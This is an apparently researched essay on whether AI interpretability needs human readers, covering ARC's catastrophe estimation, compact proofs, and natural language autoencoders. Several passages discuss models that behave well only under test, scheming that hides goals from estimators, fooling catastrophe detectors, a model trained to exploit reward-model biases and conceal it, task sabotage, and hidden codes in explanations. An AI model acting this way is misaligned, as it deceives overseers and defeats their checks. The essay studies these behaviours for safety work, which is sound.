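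Mario Krenn, who studies the use of AI in physics at the University of Tübingen, expects computers to produce solutions physicists cannot understand, probably in the near future. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) reports that Krenn calls this the "dystopia of future science" but hopes that tools, perhaps AI systems themselves, could break the solutions into manageable pieces. People may also be able to learn some of the concepts they lack, as researchers have tried to show with chess grandmasters and AlphaZero.

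The additional neurons in Cammarata's larger networks mostly drew finer distinctions within familiar categories, which gives the claim some support. A neuron for one particular car is easy to name, though, because the manufacturer has already named the car. When a neuron represents something nobody has named, a labeller using ordinary language may choose the nearest familiar word, and that description could look as clear as the others.

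## The proposals to give up human comprehension

A familiar but wrong label does harm only if a person relies on reading it. The exemption claim assumes that someone must, because it holds that an explanation succeeds only if a person understands it. Theorists at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) drop that premise and want explanations that an algorithm can use. Sceptics such as Dan Hendrycks and Advait Sarkar doubt that people can have compact, faithful explanations of large networks, and think people can manage fairly well without them.

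### Explanations for an algorithm to read

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to estimate how often an AI system would do something catastrophic. If it happens once in a trillion inputs, nobody can run enough tests to see it. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example of how an explanation could help. Suppose a detector flags an output as catastrophic only when three conditions hold together, and each holds for one input in a million. Anyone who knows from the network's structure that the conditions are independent can multiply their probabilities to get 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about 3 million samples, whereas estimating the probability of catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸.

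A person can follow this example, but ARC expects the structure of real networks to be far too complex for people to understand. It imagines an explanation written in a formal language, possibly as large as the network and just as hard to read. An algorithm called the estimator takes the explanation as input and works out the probability. Like a proof, the explanation is based on the network's structure, but it is heuristic because it may rest on unproved assumptions, such as the independence of the three conditions.

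ARC's estimator must not assume that a network behaves the same on untested inputs as on tested ones. Suppose a network outputs 1 on each of 100 tested inputs, out of 2ⁿ possible inputs, and the only available explanation implies an average output of 0. Ordinary sampling would estimate the average as 1. The estimator should return 100/2ⁿ, which is practically 0 when n is large, because the explanation includes no structure connecting the 100 inputs to the rest. This rule is meant for models that might behave well only during tests.

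ARC's standard for success, the matching sampling principle, doesn't mention a reader. Let M be the network, x a random input and G the estimator's answer. Given roughly the time that 1/ε² runs of the network would take, the estimator has to achieve

(G − E[M(x)])² ≤ ε² Var[M(x)]

The right-hand side is the squared error to expect from averaging 1/ε² random samples. With ε = 0.01, the estimator can use as much computing time as about 10,000 runs of the network, and it must be at least as accurate as averaging 10,000 samples. An explanation could meet this requirement by just stating the average, so the full version requires a single explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the network.

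These proposals also need a way to find the explanation. ARC hopes to build it up while the network trains, which might double the cost of training. Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, writes in *Returning to ARC* that he hopes gradient descent, the procedure that trains networks, could find explanations too. Interpretability would then follow Sutton's advice, since no person would supply the concepts.

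So far ARC has made the most progress on networks with random weights. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) describes a way to estimate such a network's average output without running it. The method carries summary statistics, such as means, variances and correlations, from each layer to the next. The underlying paper, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), shows in theory and in experiments that the method is more efficient than sampling when the network is wide. But random weights contain no learned structure, so the estimator needs no explanation here, and the result does not test the central idea. Hilton compares the result to part of the base case in a proof by induction and expects trained networks to be much harder.

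In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026), Michael Winer writes that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding structure in a network and passing it to an estimator. In January 2026, ARC released *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, meant as test cases. The largest one that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters, according to 4o4 AI's summary of the release, also titled *AlgZoo*.

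Christiano separates two bets behind the programme. He thinks it very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the programme fails, he thinks there is a significant chance that this will be clear within 6 to 12 months.

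### Proofs as a measure of understanding

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) used an explanation of a small network to prove the network's accuracy without relying on unproved assumptions. The network is a one-layer transformer that reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible sequences. The researchers trained 151 such networks, which got 99.92% of the sequences right on average.

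Each proof consists of a computation that takes a network's weights and returns a number b, and a mathematical argument that the accuracy of any network of this design is at least the b computed from its weights. Where the explanation doesn't cover part of the network, the computation uses whatever values for that part would lower the accuracy most. A false explanation can therefore make b lower, but b is still a valid lower bound on the accuracy.

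The simplest proof runs the network on every sequence. It gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding, but it is very long, with length measured roughly by the number of arithmetic operations. To shorten it, the researchers analyzed one network by hand, looking at its attention, the mechanism that sets how much each item in the sequence contributes to the output. The network gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, more or less regardless of their order, and copies what it attends to. The same explanation held for the other 150 networks.

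Gross and colleagues used this insight to shorten the proof in stages. Attention takes a weighted average, so if the network can handle each smaller number as the only distraction, it can also handle a mixture of them. To cover the sequence 12, 50, 7, 30, for example, the proof can check sequences such as 12, 50, 12, 30 and 7, 50, 7, 30. It then needs to consider only the largest number, the last number and one other. The computation this proof requires grows with the cube of how many different numbers there are, so they call it cubic. To reduce the computation further, their sub-cubic proofs treat all sufficiently small distractions as one group and assume the worst case within it, because attention depends almost entirely on a number's size.

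A proof that assumes the worst case too many times guarantees very little. Suppose two parts of the network depend on the same number y. If a proof takes the worst case for each part separately, it may use y = 3 for one and y = 60 for the other, although y has only one value for any given input. The researchers knew from their analysis that some parts hardly vary with certain numbers, so they could move most of what depends on y into one term and use a single value of y for both parts. This roughly doubled the guaranteed accuracy with about the same amount of computation.

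| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Cubic | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic, with the correction for y | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without it | about 2 million | 34.9% |

These numbers measure understanding in a way that doesn't depend on whether any person understands the explanation. A better explanation should give a stronger guarantee from a proof of the same length, or the same guarantee from a shorter proof. Gross and colleagues also counted how many free numbers in each proof have to be filled in by observation. The count fell from about a billion for the brute-force proof to about 16,000 for the cubic one and 8,000 for the sub-cubic ones. Among proofs that used the same simplification, the guarantee tended to be stronger for the networks that the simplification fitted better, so the measure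 reflects faithfulness as well as brevity.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a test for mechanistic explanations from any source. The argument for applying the bitter lesson depends on a score for explanations that a computer can calculate, and compact proofs provide one. But they remove people only from the scoring. In this study, people found the explanation, devised the simplifications and designed all 102 proof strategies.

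### Whether proofs work for larger models

Researchers have since extended the method, though mostly to other small networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) turned rival explanations of the same networks into proofs, and the new explanation gave stronger guarantees from shorter proofs than the earlier ones. For a substantial fraction of the networks, the guarantee came close to the true accuracy. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) addressed MLP layers, which the network of Gross and colleagues lacked. It aimed for a proof that avoids running the layer on every input and requires computation that grows only in proportion to the number of weights.

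One of two obstacles to applying proofs to large models is the labour of writing a new proof for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes to automate this with a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that uses one dictionary for many layers. A general recipe for turning crosscoders into proofs would work on any model that has a crosscoder.

The other obstacle is that errors can accumulate. Gross and colleagues found that small inaccuracies in their simplifications could, in the worst case, combine into an error orders of magnitude larger than the real one. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice. The crosscoder recipe has the same weakness, because each layer can amplify the error it receives. If every layer could double an error, twelve layers could turn 0.01 into about 41. The recipe therefore gives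 no useful guarantee about a whole model, even a small one trained to write children's stories, although it does give meaningful bounds within single MLP layers.

Other researchers ask for guarantees only near particular inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) automates the search for circuits in standard vision models. The program removes one component at a time, and keeps the removal only if a verifier can prove that the remaining circuit still agrees with the full network across a small region around each chosen image. Circuits found by ordinary sampling methods stopped agreeing with the full network after tiny changes to the image.

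*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) applies verifiers to language models one layer at a time. It bounds how far an SAE's reconstruction can differ from the real activations when synonyms replace words in a sentence. Retraining a GPT-2 SAE to suit the verifier cut this bound by about 90%. However, only two or three of a sentence's 20 strongest features were guaranteed to remain among the strongest after such replacements. The SAE may not be the cause, since GPT-2's own next-word prediction changed for 21% of the smallest rewordings. The verifiers cannot yet follow a set of inputs through the whole model.

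### Doubts about explaining complex systems

In a 2025 essay for AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that better tools will close this gap. They argue that large networks are complex systems, whose behaviour comes from countless weak connections among a huge number of parts. Weather is another such system, and meteorologists forecast it without tracing every molecule. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while a person can work with perhaps a paragraph of explanation. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, developers could probably have built a far smaller model. A summary also leaves out edge cases, which are often where the danger lies.

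They support this with earlier results from the field. In 2021 researchers found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to have a clear meaning, but on a different collection of text it responded most strongly to other kinds of sentences. In 2023 a DeepMind team spent months finding the parts of its 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla that handled one task, and those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

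The network that picks the largest of four numbers supports the point about edge cases. The sentence "it attends to larger numbers and copies them" describes the network well. Yet the shortest proofs, which rely most on that description, guarantee only about 70% accuracy for a network that is right 99.9% of the time. A summary can therefore be true and readable but too incomplete to rule out failures. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using methods from physics to limit how much the discarded detail can matter, but so far this is a research agenda without results.

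The argument from size is less convincing for narrower questions. Nobody can summarise in one paragraph everything a terabyte of weights does, but a single refusal may well have a short explanation. Hendrycks and Hiscott want interpretability to work top-down, starting with patterns of activity across many neurons. They say that this approach, representation engineering, has already made models more honest and harder to attack. A person still has to recognise that a pattern represents honesty, so Hendrycks and Hiscott give up on mechanism more than on comprehension. Lindsey describes a later shift at Anthropic away from complete mechanisms, which fits their advice fairly well.

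Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, shares the premise but is less troubled by it. Too much detail confuses people, so explanations have to stay about the same length as models grow, and they leave out more and more of the computation. Sarkar concludes that explanation will probably lose the race against complexity.

Useful models usually come before explanations of them, and some never need one. Astronomers predicted the movements of the planets accurately for centuries with a theory that put the Earth at the centre. People use most technology for low-stakes tasks. In interviews and diary studies about recommender systems and search suggestions, people seldom wanted explanations, and reading one could take more effort than it was worth.

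The example from astronomy works because the planets kept moving as they always had. It is less reassuring about how a model will behave in conditions that nobody has tested. Sarkar exempts high-stakes uses such as diagnosing disease, and notes that one general model may serve both high-stakes and low-stakes uses. That exemption covers much more now than it did in 2022, because the models that complete people's emails also run as agents, some of which have attacked real systems.

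### What people still have to decide

Proposals that drop the human reader still need human judgement. For a compact proof, someone has to choose the score and which inputs count. A model guaranteed to be 95% accurate on random sequences could still make its errors on the sequences that matter to the user. ARC's estimator needs a catastrophe detector, and ARC admits that a smarter model might fool one built from today's language models. Winer says the most neglected part of ARC's agenda is the choice of what to align a model to.

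These decisions require people to understand what counts as a catastrophe, which is much less demanding than understanding the network, so the decisions support only the weak exemption claim.

People also need grounds for trusting the machine that reads the explanation. A proof gives them good grounds, because the checker can be a short program that experts understand completely, and an error in the explanation only weakens the result. A heuristic explanation lacks that protection, so an error can make its estimate far too low. If the three conditions in ARC's example always occurred together, the true probability of catastrophe would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

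The Alignment Research Center (ARC) replies that such a coincidence must have a cause in the network's structure, and that a good explanation would include that cause. But the estimator cannot detect when an explanation has left something out. In the version that builds explanations during training, ARC does not require the estimator to verify them. It relies instead on a guarantee, not yet established, that the estimates will be accurate on average across training runs.

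In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, former ARC researcher David Matolcsi raises the more specific worry that the search might never explain scheming, in which a model hides its real goals, because scheming doesn't affect how well the model performs in training. The estimate would then make the model look safest when the estimate was most wrong. A later comment by someone who has returned to ARC says that, as of 2026, ARC has much clearer answers to most such questions.

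Some questions about a model's behaviour cannot be answered with a number, however accurate. Suppose a developer estimates that a model will sabotage one task in 10,000. The developer can refuse to release the model, or train it until the estimate falls, which is ARC's plan. Neither step requires anyone to know why the model sabotages tasks, but investigators ask why after an incident. Lindsey reports a growing need to investigate misbehaviour forensically, trace it to its causes, and explain those causes clearly to the public. Such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on what in its situation drove the decision. Investigators could not learn this from a formal explanation as large as the network. Another model could translate the explanation, but making the translation both readable and true would raise the problems that ARC set out to avoid.

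### Purposes with and without a reader

Whether an explanation needs a human reader therefore depends on its purpose:

| Purpose | What people need to understand |
|---|---|
| Estimating how often a rare failure happens | The definition of the failure, and why the estimator deserves trust |
| Guaranteeing accuracy on a task | The task, the inputs and the proof checker |
| Comparing explanations of one network | The scoring rule |
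| Training a failure out of a model | The definition of the failure, and whether the estimate survives the training |
| Raising an alarm during use | Enough about the cause to choose a response |
| Finding out why a model misbehaved | The cause, in terms that suggest a remedy |
| Accounting for a decision to the public | The reasons for the decision |
| Learning something new from a model | The new idea itself |

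The first four purposes can, at least in principle, be achieved without human comprehension of the network, so the exemption claim fails for them. Nobody has yet achieved any of them this way for a large language model. An alarm is an intermediate case, because a program can shut a model down without any human understanding, but someone has to decide whether to turn it back on.

For the last three, an explanation does need a reader, but the reader rarely needs all of it. If a model attacked a server because it mistook the server for part of a test, an investigator who learns this can change the test or the training without following the arithmetic behind the mistake.

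## Where a trained interpreter gets its human concepts

When an investigator needs to read an explanation, it must use concepts the investigator has. According to the exemption claim, spending computation to optimize a score that does not take readers into account will not produce such an explanation. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, released in May 2026, come close to testing this directly. They are trained on a score of that kind, yet they produce English that people can follow.

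### From an activation to English and back

A natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the target model. The verbalizer takes one activation and writes a description of it. The reconstructor then predicts the activation from the description alone.

A language model normally starts by looking up a list of numbers for each token it reads. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prompt the verbalizer to write four or five snippets of text about a vector, and where the vector should appear, they insert the activation in place of a token's numbers. The reconstructor keeps only the target's layers up to the one the activation came from, about two-thirds of the way through the model in the main experiments. It reads the description inside a fixed prompt, and a simple learned map turns its last activation into the reconstruction.

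Let h be the original activation, z the description and R(z) the reconstruction. The researchers scale every activation to length 1 and train both copies to minimise the average of

‖h − R(z)‖²

over many activations. They report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − R(z)‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the mean activation. Perfect reconstruction gives an FVE of 1. A verbalizer that wrote the same sentence about every activation would score at most 0, because the reconstructor could do no better than guess the mean.

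Suppose there are only two activations, (0.6, 0.8) from a text about cars and (0.8, −0.6) from a text about dogs. Their mean is (0.7, 0.1), and each activation's squared distance from it is 0.5. If the reconstructor turns "about cars" into (0.8, 0.6) and "about dogs" into (0.6, −0.8), each squared error is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. The FVE is then 1 − 0.08/0.5 = 0.84.

The score would also be 0.84 if the verbalizer wrote "zq" for cars and "vx" for dogs, or even if it swapped the words "car" and "dog", provided the reconstructor had learned the code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their objective doesn't require the text to be readable or its meaning to be related to the activation. All these codes fit equally well, like the rotated descriptions in the theorem of Locatello and colleagues.

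One copy, the reconstructor, learns by ordinary regression, with the description as input and the original activation as the target. The other, the verbalizer, learns by reinforcement. In the versions for open models, it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely.

### What kept the text readable

Both copies start as a language model that can already write English, but this was not enough. The verbalizer had not been trained on late-layer activations inserted where a word should be, so it wrote nonsense. In some early runs that started this way, more training raised the FVE while the text became too garbled to read, which strongly supports the weak exemption claim.

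The researchers therefore added a warm start, a period of supervised training on example descriptions. They cut off passages at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to name the four or five features a language model would most need in order to predict what comes next, concentrating on what the model must be "thinking about" at that point. One passage on Korean history broke off partway through the word "Joseon". Claude's summary included the unfinished name of the dynasty, the formal style of a chronicle, and the cabinet meeting the text was about to describe.

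The verbalizer then learned to produce each summary from its activation, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. This usually brought the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4. Claude had seen the text but not the activations, so its summaries were guesses about what a model would represent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that the prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and inevitably introduces unknown biases. They tried to limit these biases by using mostly ordinary text rather than conversations, where Claude might speculate about an assistant's motives, but they did not study them carefully.

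The last safeguard is a penalty for drifting away from the warm start. As Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe it, the penalty compares the probabilities that the verbalizer now gives to possible next tokens with the ones it gave just after the warm start. For one position in the text, it is

Σ p(t) log(p(t)/q(t))

where p(t) is the current probability of token t and q(t) is the earlier one. If the warm-started verbalizer would have written "zq" once in a thousand times and now always writes it, the penalty is log 1000, or about 6.9. If its probabilities haven't changed, the penalty is zero. A private code therefore has to improve reconstruction by enough to outweigh the penalty. But the penalty favours text that resembles Claude's summaries, whether or not it is clear or true.

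Researchers later tested how much the summaries matter by changing them for a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. When every summary ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, reinforcement learning removed that sentence, which took up space and carried no information about the activation, within the first 100 of about 780 steps. False summaries had a more lasting effect. An autoencoder that started from deliberately false summaries reached an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for one with a normal start, but a judge model rated only 0.7% of its claims true. The figure for the normal one was 7.6%, down from 21% at the start.

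In this model, training for reconstruction removed useless content but corrected very little false content. The experiment used far less data than Anthropic did, and even the false descriptions usually kept the passage's last word and rough subject, which may be most of what reconstruction requires. Still, the result suggests that the true statements in these descriptions depend a good deal on the warm start.

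### Results of the training

Reinforcement learning raised the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8 in Anthropic's models. The FVE grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain of the same size required multiplying the total number of steps by about the same factor. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, going from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors.

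The descriptions also became more informative. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran five tests in which they could anticipate what an activation should contain, and scores improved for Claude Haiku 3.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Some gains were small. The autoencoder for Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86% on a classification test, so nearly all of its final score came from the warm start. Opus 4.6 also had the lowest FVE of the three models but the best scores on four of the five tests. Differences between the models make that hard to interpret, but FVE evidently doesn't measure how much a reader learns.

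Writing quality got steadily worse, unsurprisingly, since the training did not reward it. Removing the logarithm from the verbalizer's reward may be an easy way to fix part of the decline. The researchers had added it for technical reasons that no longer applied, and informal experiments without it gave clearly better writing at the same FVE, though training was slower.

The verbalizers also made many false claims about the text. Most got the theme right but the details wrong. For a passage on Korean historical records, for example, a verbalizer named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even though removing them from a description damaged the reconstruction less than removing true claims did.

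*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) offers an explanation. The training score compares a reconstruction with one activation and never compares a true description with a false one. Denamganaï tested one of the released autoencoders, using its own reconstructor as the judge. True descriptions scored higher than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. They scored higher than fluent descriptions with a single claim changed only 60.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This second figure comes from only 35 comparisons, so it is compatible with guessing.

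A readable description could still hide a private code, for example in the order of the snippets or the choice between synonyms. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for one by shuffling the snippets, paraphrasing them and translating them into French. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, and the loss did not grow during training. The French translation is the most informative test because it would remove a code based on particular English words but preserve their meaning. Cutting a description to two or three sentences lowered the FVE much more, as expected when most of the content is removed. Denamganaï had an unrelated model reword the descriptions, which moved the reconstruction only 2.1% of the way towards a different activation's description. Anthropic's researchers nevertheless think a code would probably emerge with enough training.

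They also have some positive evidence that the words carry their ordinary meanings. Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activation at the line break suggested that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. When they scaled the difference up enough, the model stopped writing "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The method worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

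### An audit with and without the autoencoder

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compared the autoencoder with an SAE on a practical task. Anthropic had earlier trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford paper. Reward models are programs that score a model's answers during training, and according to the documents they share 52 odd preferences, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so. An auditing agent then had to discover the single motive behind its strange behaviour.

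In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents that could not see the training data found the motive 12% to 15% of the time with the autoencoder. Without it, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

Both the autoencoder and the SAE were trained on generic text that did not include the invented documents. The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea connecting chocolate to the other habits. An SAE's dictionary can contain only concepts that appear often enough in its training text. The verbalizer could use any English phrase, and it sometimes described a habit as an example of a known bias in reward models or named the Oxford study.

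The verbalizer had the concept because it started as a copy of the audited model, which had been trained on the documents. Nobody had to think of the concept and add it to the interpreter. But this also makes the result harder to interpret, because the verbalizer might mention the study based on its training when the activation contains only a hint of it.

The advantage was also limited to certain conditions. An autoencoder trained on a later layer did not bring up reward models. When agents could search the pretraining documents alone, searching worked so well that the autoencoder added nothing. The autoencoder also helped agents explain the habits they had found, but it did not help them find significantly more.

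It may be most useful for suggesting ideas that nobody would have thought to test. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions showed that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. The researchers only had to check an unexpected idea that appeared in plain text, whereas Olah and colleagues had needed long inspection to find features they did not expect.

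### How much the pretrained model already supplies

The warm start may have taught the verbalizer to put activations into words, or it may mainly have brought out an ability the model already had from pretraining. Evidence for the second explanation comes from experiments that change the model much less.

Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, left the language model entirely unchanged. They inserted a vector into a prompt that asks what it means, after passing the vector through a small adapter:

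f(h) = αh + b

Here α is a single number and b is a list as long as the activation. For Llama-3.1-8B, that makes 4,097 trained numbers, compared with the model's 8 billion weights. The training examples were vectors paired with descriptions, such as an SAE's directions with their automatically generated labels.

The list b is the same for every vector, so it cannot contain information about any one of them, yet it accounted for about 85% of the improvement. It seems to set the kind of answer the model gives. When the researchers fed in a vector of zeros, the model produced generic descriptions in the style of the training labels. When they trained an adapter on labels in capital letters, the descriptions were also in capitals but still accurate. The content of the descriptions must therefore have come from the activation and from what the model already knew.

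In one test, Pepper and colleagues made vectors for nearly 50,000 Wikipedia topics and checked whether the model's description identified the right topic. The unchanged model's descriptions did so about 1% of the time, and the 4,097-number adapter raised this to 79%. A much larger adapter reached 94% but transferred poorly to SAE directions.

Adapters could also produce better labels than the ones they were trained on. To score a label, the researchers had a model write text to match it and checked whether the text activated the direction. On Llama-3.3-70B, a slightly larger adapter scored 70%, while its training labels scored 50%, or 60% with paraphrases added. For one direction in the smaller Llama, the original label, "The assistant should complete a code snippet", scored 2%, while the adapter's label, about event listeners and callback functions in code, scored 100%. Pepper and colleagues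 compare this to fitting a line through noisy data, where the line can be more accurate than the individual points. On a different test, in which a judge uses the label to recognise text that activates the direction, the adapter for the 8-billion-parameter model did only as well as the original labels.

The adapters also worked on ordinary activations. Asked to complete "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of", Llama answers "Athens" without mentioning Plato. For 91% of 500 questions like this, at least one of the adapter's descriptions included the unstated name, against 56% without an adapter. But there were ten descriptions per question at every layer and token, and only a few percent of them contained the name, so an investigator who did not already know it would have many other descriptions to sort through.

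A similar experiment used steering vectors in place of the usual training for an activation oracle. Steering vectors are fixed lists of numbers added to the model's activations at every layer. For Qwen3-8B, they contain about 295,000 trained numbers, compared with about 175 million in the usual method. The steering vectors came close to the full oracle at finding secret words but did clearly worse at recovering facts about invented people.

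A few thousand numbers cannot hold a dictionary of human concepts, so the connection between activations and words must be mostly in the pretrained model, which learned it from human text. This connection also seems to get stronger with scale. Pepper and colleagues found that in Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, the adapters improved faster with model size than the models' ability to describe the same topics directly, without naming them.

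### Existing tools as teachers

In work first released in November 2025, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, use the output of older interpretability methods as training data. Their explainers learn to answer three kinds of questions:

- **Features.** What kind of input activates a given direction? The correct answer is an automated SAE label.
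- **Interventions.** What happens to the output if part of an activation is swapped? The researchers run the model on "Paris is the capital of", replace part of its activation with one from "Rome is the capital of", and record the new answer.
- **Inputs.** Would the answer change if a hint were missing from the question? The researchers remove the hint and run the model again.

A person or a labelling model chooses the words for feature labels. The answers to the other two kinds of questions are measurements, so an explainer can learn to state them in English without anyone judging whether its explanations are good, although people chose which interventions to ask about.

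After training, Llama-3.1-8B scored 76 out of 100 for agreement with the reference label on new SAE features. Copying the label of the most similar training feature scored 59, and the best of five attempts by an untrained model scored 40. The trained model needed only 0.8% of the training data to do about as well as copying did with all of it. It also worked on whole activations, which it had not seen in training.

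Li and colleagues suggest that a model has privileged access to its own internals, and their results partly support this. Llama-3.1-70B is much more capable than the target, a smaller relative, but scored only 64 at explaining it. Its score rose to 74 when the researchers first trained a map from the target's activations to its own. Llama-3-8B, an earlier version of the target, explained the target as well as the target explained itself, so having similar activations seems to matter more than being the same model. Qwen3-8B scored a fairly good 70 on SAE features, but on whole activations it scored less than half as much as the Llama models of its size. Besides good English, an interpreter evidently needs to connect English with the particular activations it reads, and a close relative of the target starts with much of that connection in place.

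The results of hand-built analysis can therefore serve as training examples, much as labelled photographs did for computer vision. The numbered arguments at the start left out this role. However, an explainer trained on these results also learns from the tools' mistakes, and it cannot learn from them about kinds of structure that no existing tool measures.

### Concepts supplied as labels

Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable language models, puts human concepts into the model during training. According to its technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), its pipeline extracted hundreds of millions of free-form tags from millions of documents and merged them into just over 33,000 concepts. The company then trained an annotator, which marked the concepts that occur in each chunk of a corpus of more than a trillion tokens.

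A concept module sits between the body of the model and its output. It splits the model's final representation into three parts:

h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

k̂ contains concepts from the list, û contains further concepts the model finds during training, and ε is the remainder. Because the output step is linear, the score for each possible next word is the sum of the three parts' contributions. If "Austin" gets a score of 2.8, for example, 2.1 might come from listed concepts, 0.6 from discovered ones and 0.1 from the remainder.

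Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) reports how this arrangement behaves as models grow. The company trained models across a thousandfold range of compute and measured how well they detected the listed concepts, how cleanly they separated listed from discovered ones, how much of each prediction passed through concepts, and how well each concept's effect on the output matched its human label. All four measures improved with compute. Guide Labs then fitted each measure m to the number of parameters P and the number of training tokens D:

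m(P, D) = e ± (A/P^α + B/D^β)

The exponents α and β set how quickly the measure approaches its limit e as the model or the data grows. Larger models were better at detecting and separating concepts, while more data mainly improved the match with human meanings. Training compute is roughly proportional to P times D, so doubling the parameters and halving the data uses about the same compute. The resulting model should detect and separate concepts better, but its concepts should match human meanings slightly less well.

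The loss in ability appears modest. Madsen and colleagues say that their largest model, Steerling-8B, comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times as much compute.

These are a company's results about its own product, and the measures test an interface that the company trained the models to provide. They do not show that ordinary models become more readable with scale. They also do not cover concepts missing from the list, which the module can put into û without a human name. But the study suggests that once people supply the concepts, more computation can strengthen the connection between a network and those concepts. This counts against the expectation that scale will weaken that connection.

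### Whether human text counts as human knowledge

The four main approaches use human input at different points:

| Approach | Human input beyond the pretraining text | What the training rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Natural language autoencoder | A prompt for Claude's summaries and a penalty for drifting from them | Rebuilding the activation |
| Small adapter | Descriptions of chosen directions | Reproducing the descriptions |
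| Explainers trained by Li and colleagues | Tools that label features and measure interventions | Reproducing the tools' answers |
| Steerling-8B | A method for building and applying the concept list | Predicting text while detecting the concepts |

Trained interpreters don't need a person to analyse each new network, but they all depend on enormous amounts of human writing. People disagree about whether that dependence makes a system an example of the bitter lesson or an exception to it.

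In the essay for ICLR Blogposts, Rogers argues that scaling has made language models more dependent on human knowledge. Developers now select training data to raise scores on particular benchmarks. Rogers compares this to the old practice of writing hundreds of rules by hand, except that hundreds of examples now replace each rule. Synthetic text still depends on human knowledge, because the model that generates it learned from people. The same is true of Claude's summaries. Rogers concludes that systems can't avoid depending on people when human knowledge is a large part of what they have to model. Interpretability for human readers seems to be such a case, since a description has to make sense to the reader as well as match the network.

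In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, titled *Richard Sutton*, Sutton said that language models clearly use massive computation but are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of the bitter lesson. Patel suggested that human text could at least serve as a starting point for learning from experience. Sutton replied that this had always been possible in principle but had always turned out badly in practice, because people get locked into the approach based on human knowledge.

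A natural language autoencoder fits that description well. It starts from human knowledge, supplied by the warm start, and then improves against something it can check. Running the target on more text produces more activations, much as playing more Go produces more games, and the error of each reconstruction can be computed exactly. Sutton would presumably expect the human part to become a handicap, and he may be right about reconstruction. A system free to abandon English might well rebuild activations better, and the garbled runs were still improving when people could no longer read their output.

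The comparison with Go then fails. AlphaZero could drop human openings because nobody needed them to determine who had won, but English is what people wanted from the autoencoder. The penalty that keeps it using English is therefore part of the goal, and Sutton's history of failed shortcuts does not count against it in the same way.

A follower of Sutton could answer that the researchers chose the wrong goal. If the goal is understanding, training should reward it directly, as Steinhardt proposed, using a model in place of the reader. An interpreter could then learn from experience which descriptions help readers, instead of imitating Claude's guesses. None of the four approaches does this yet.

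### What each position can claim

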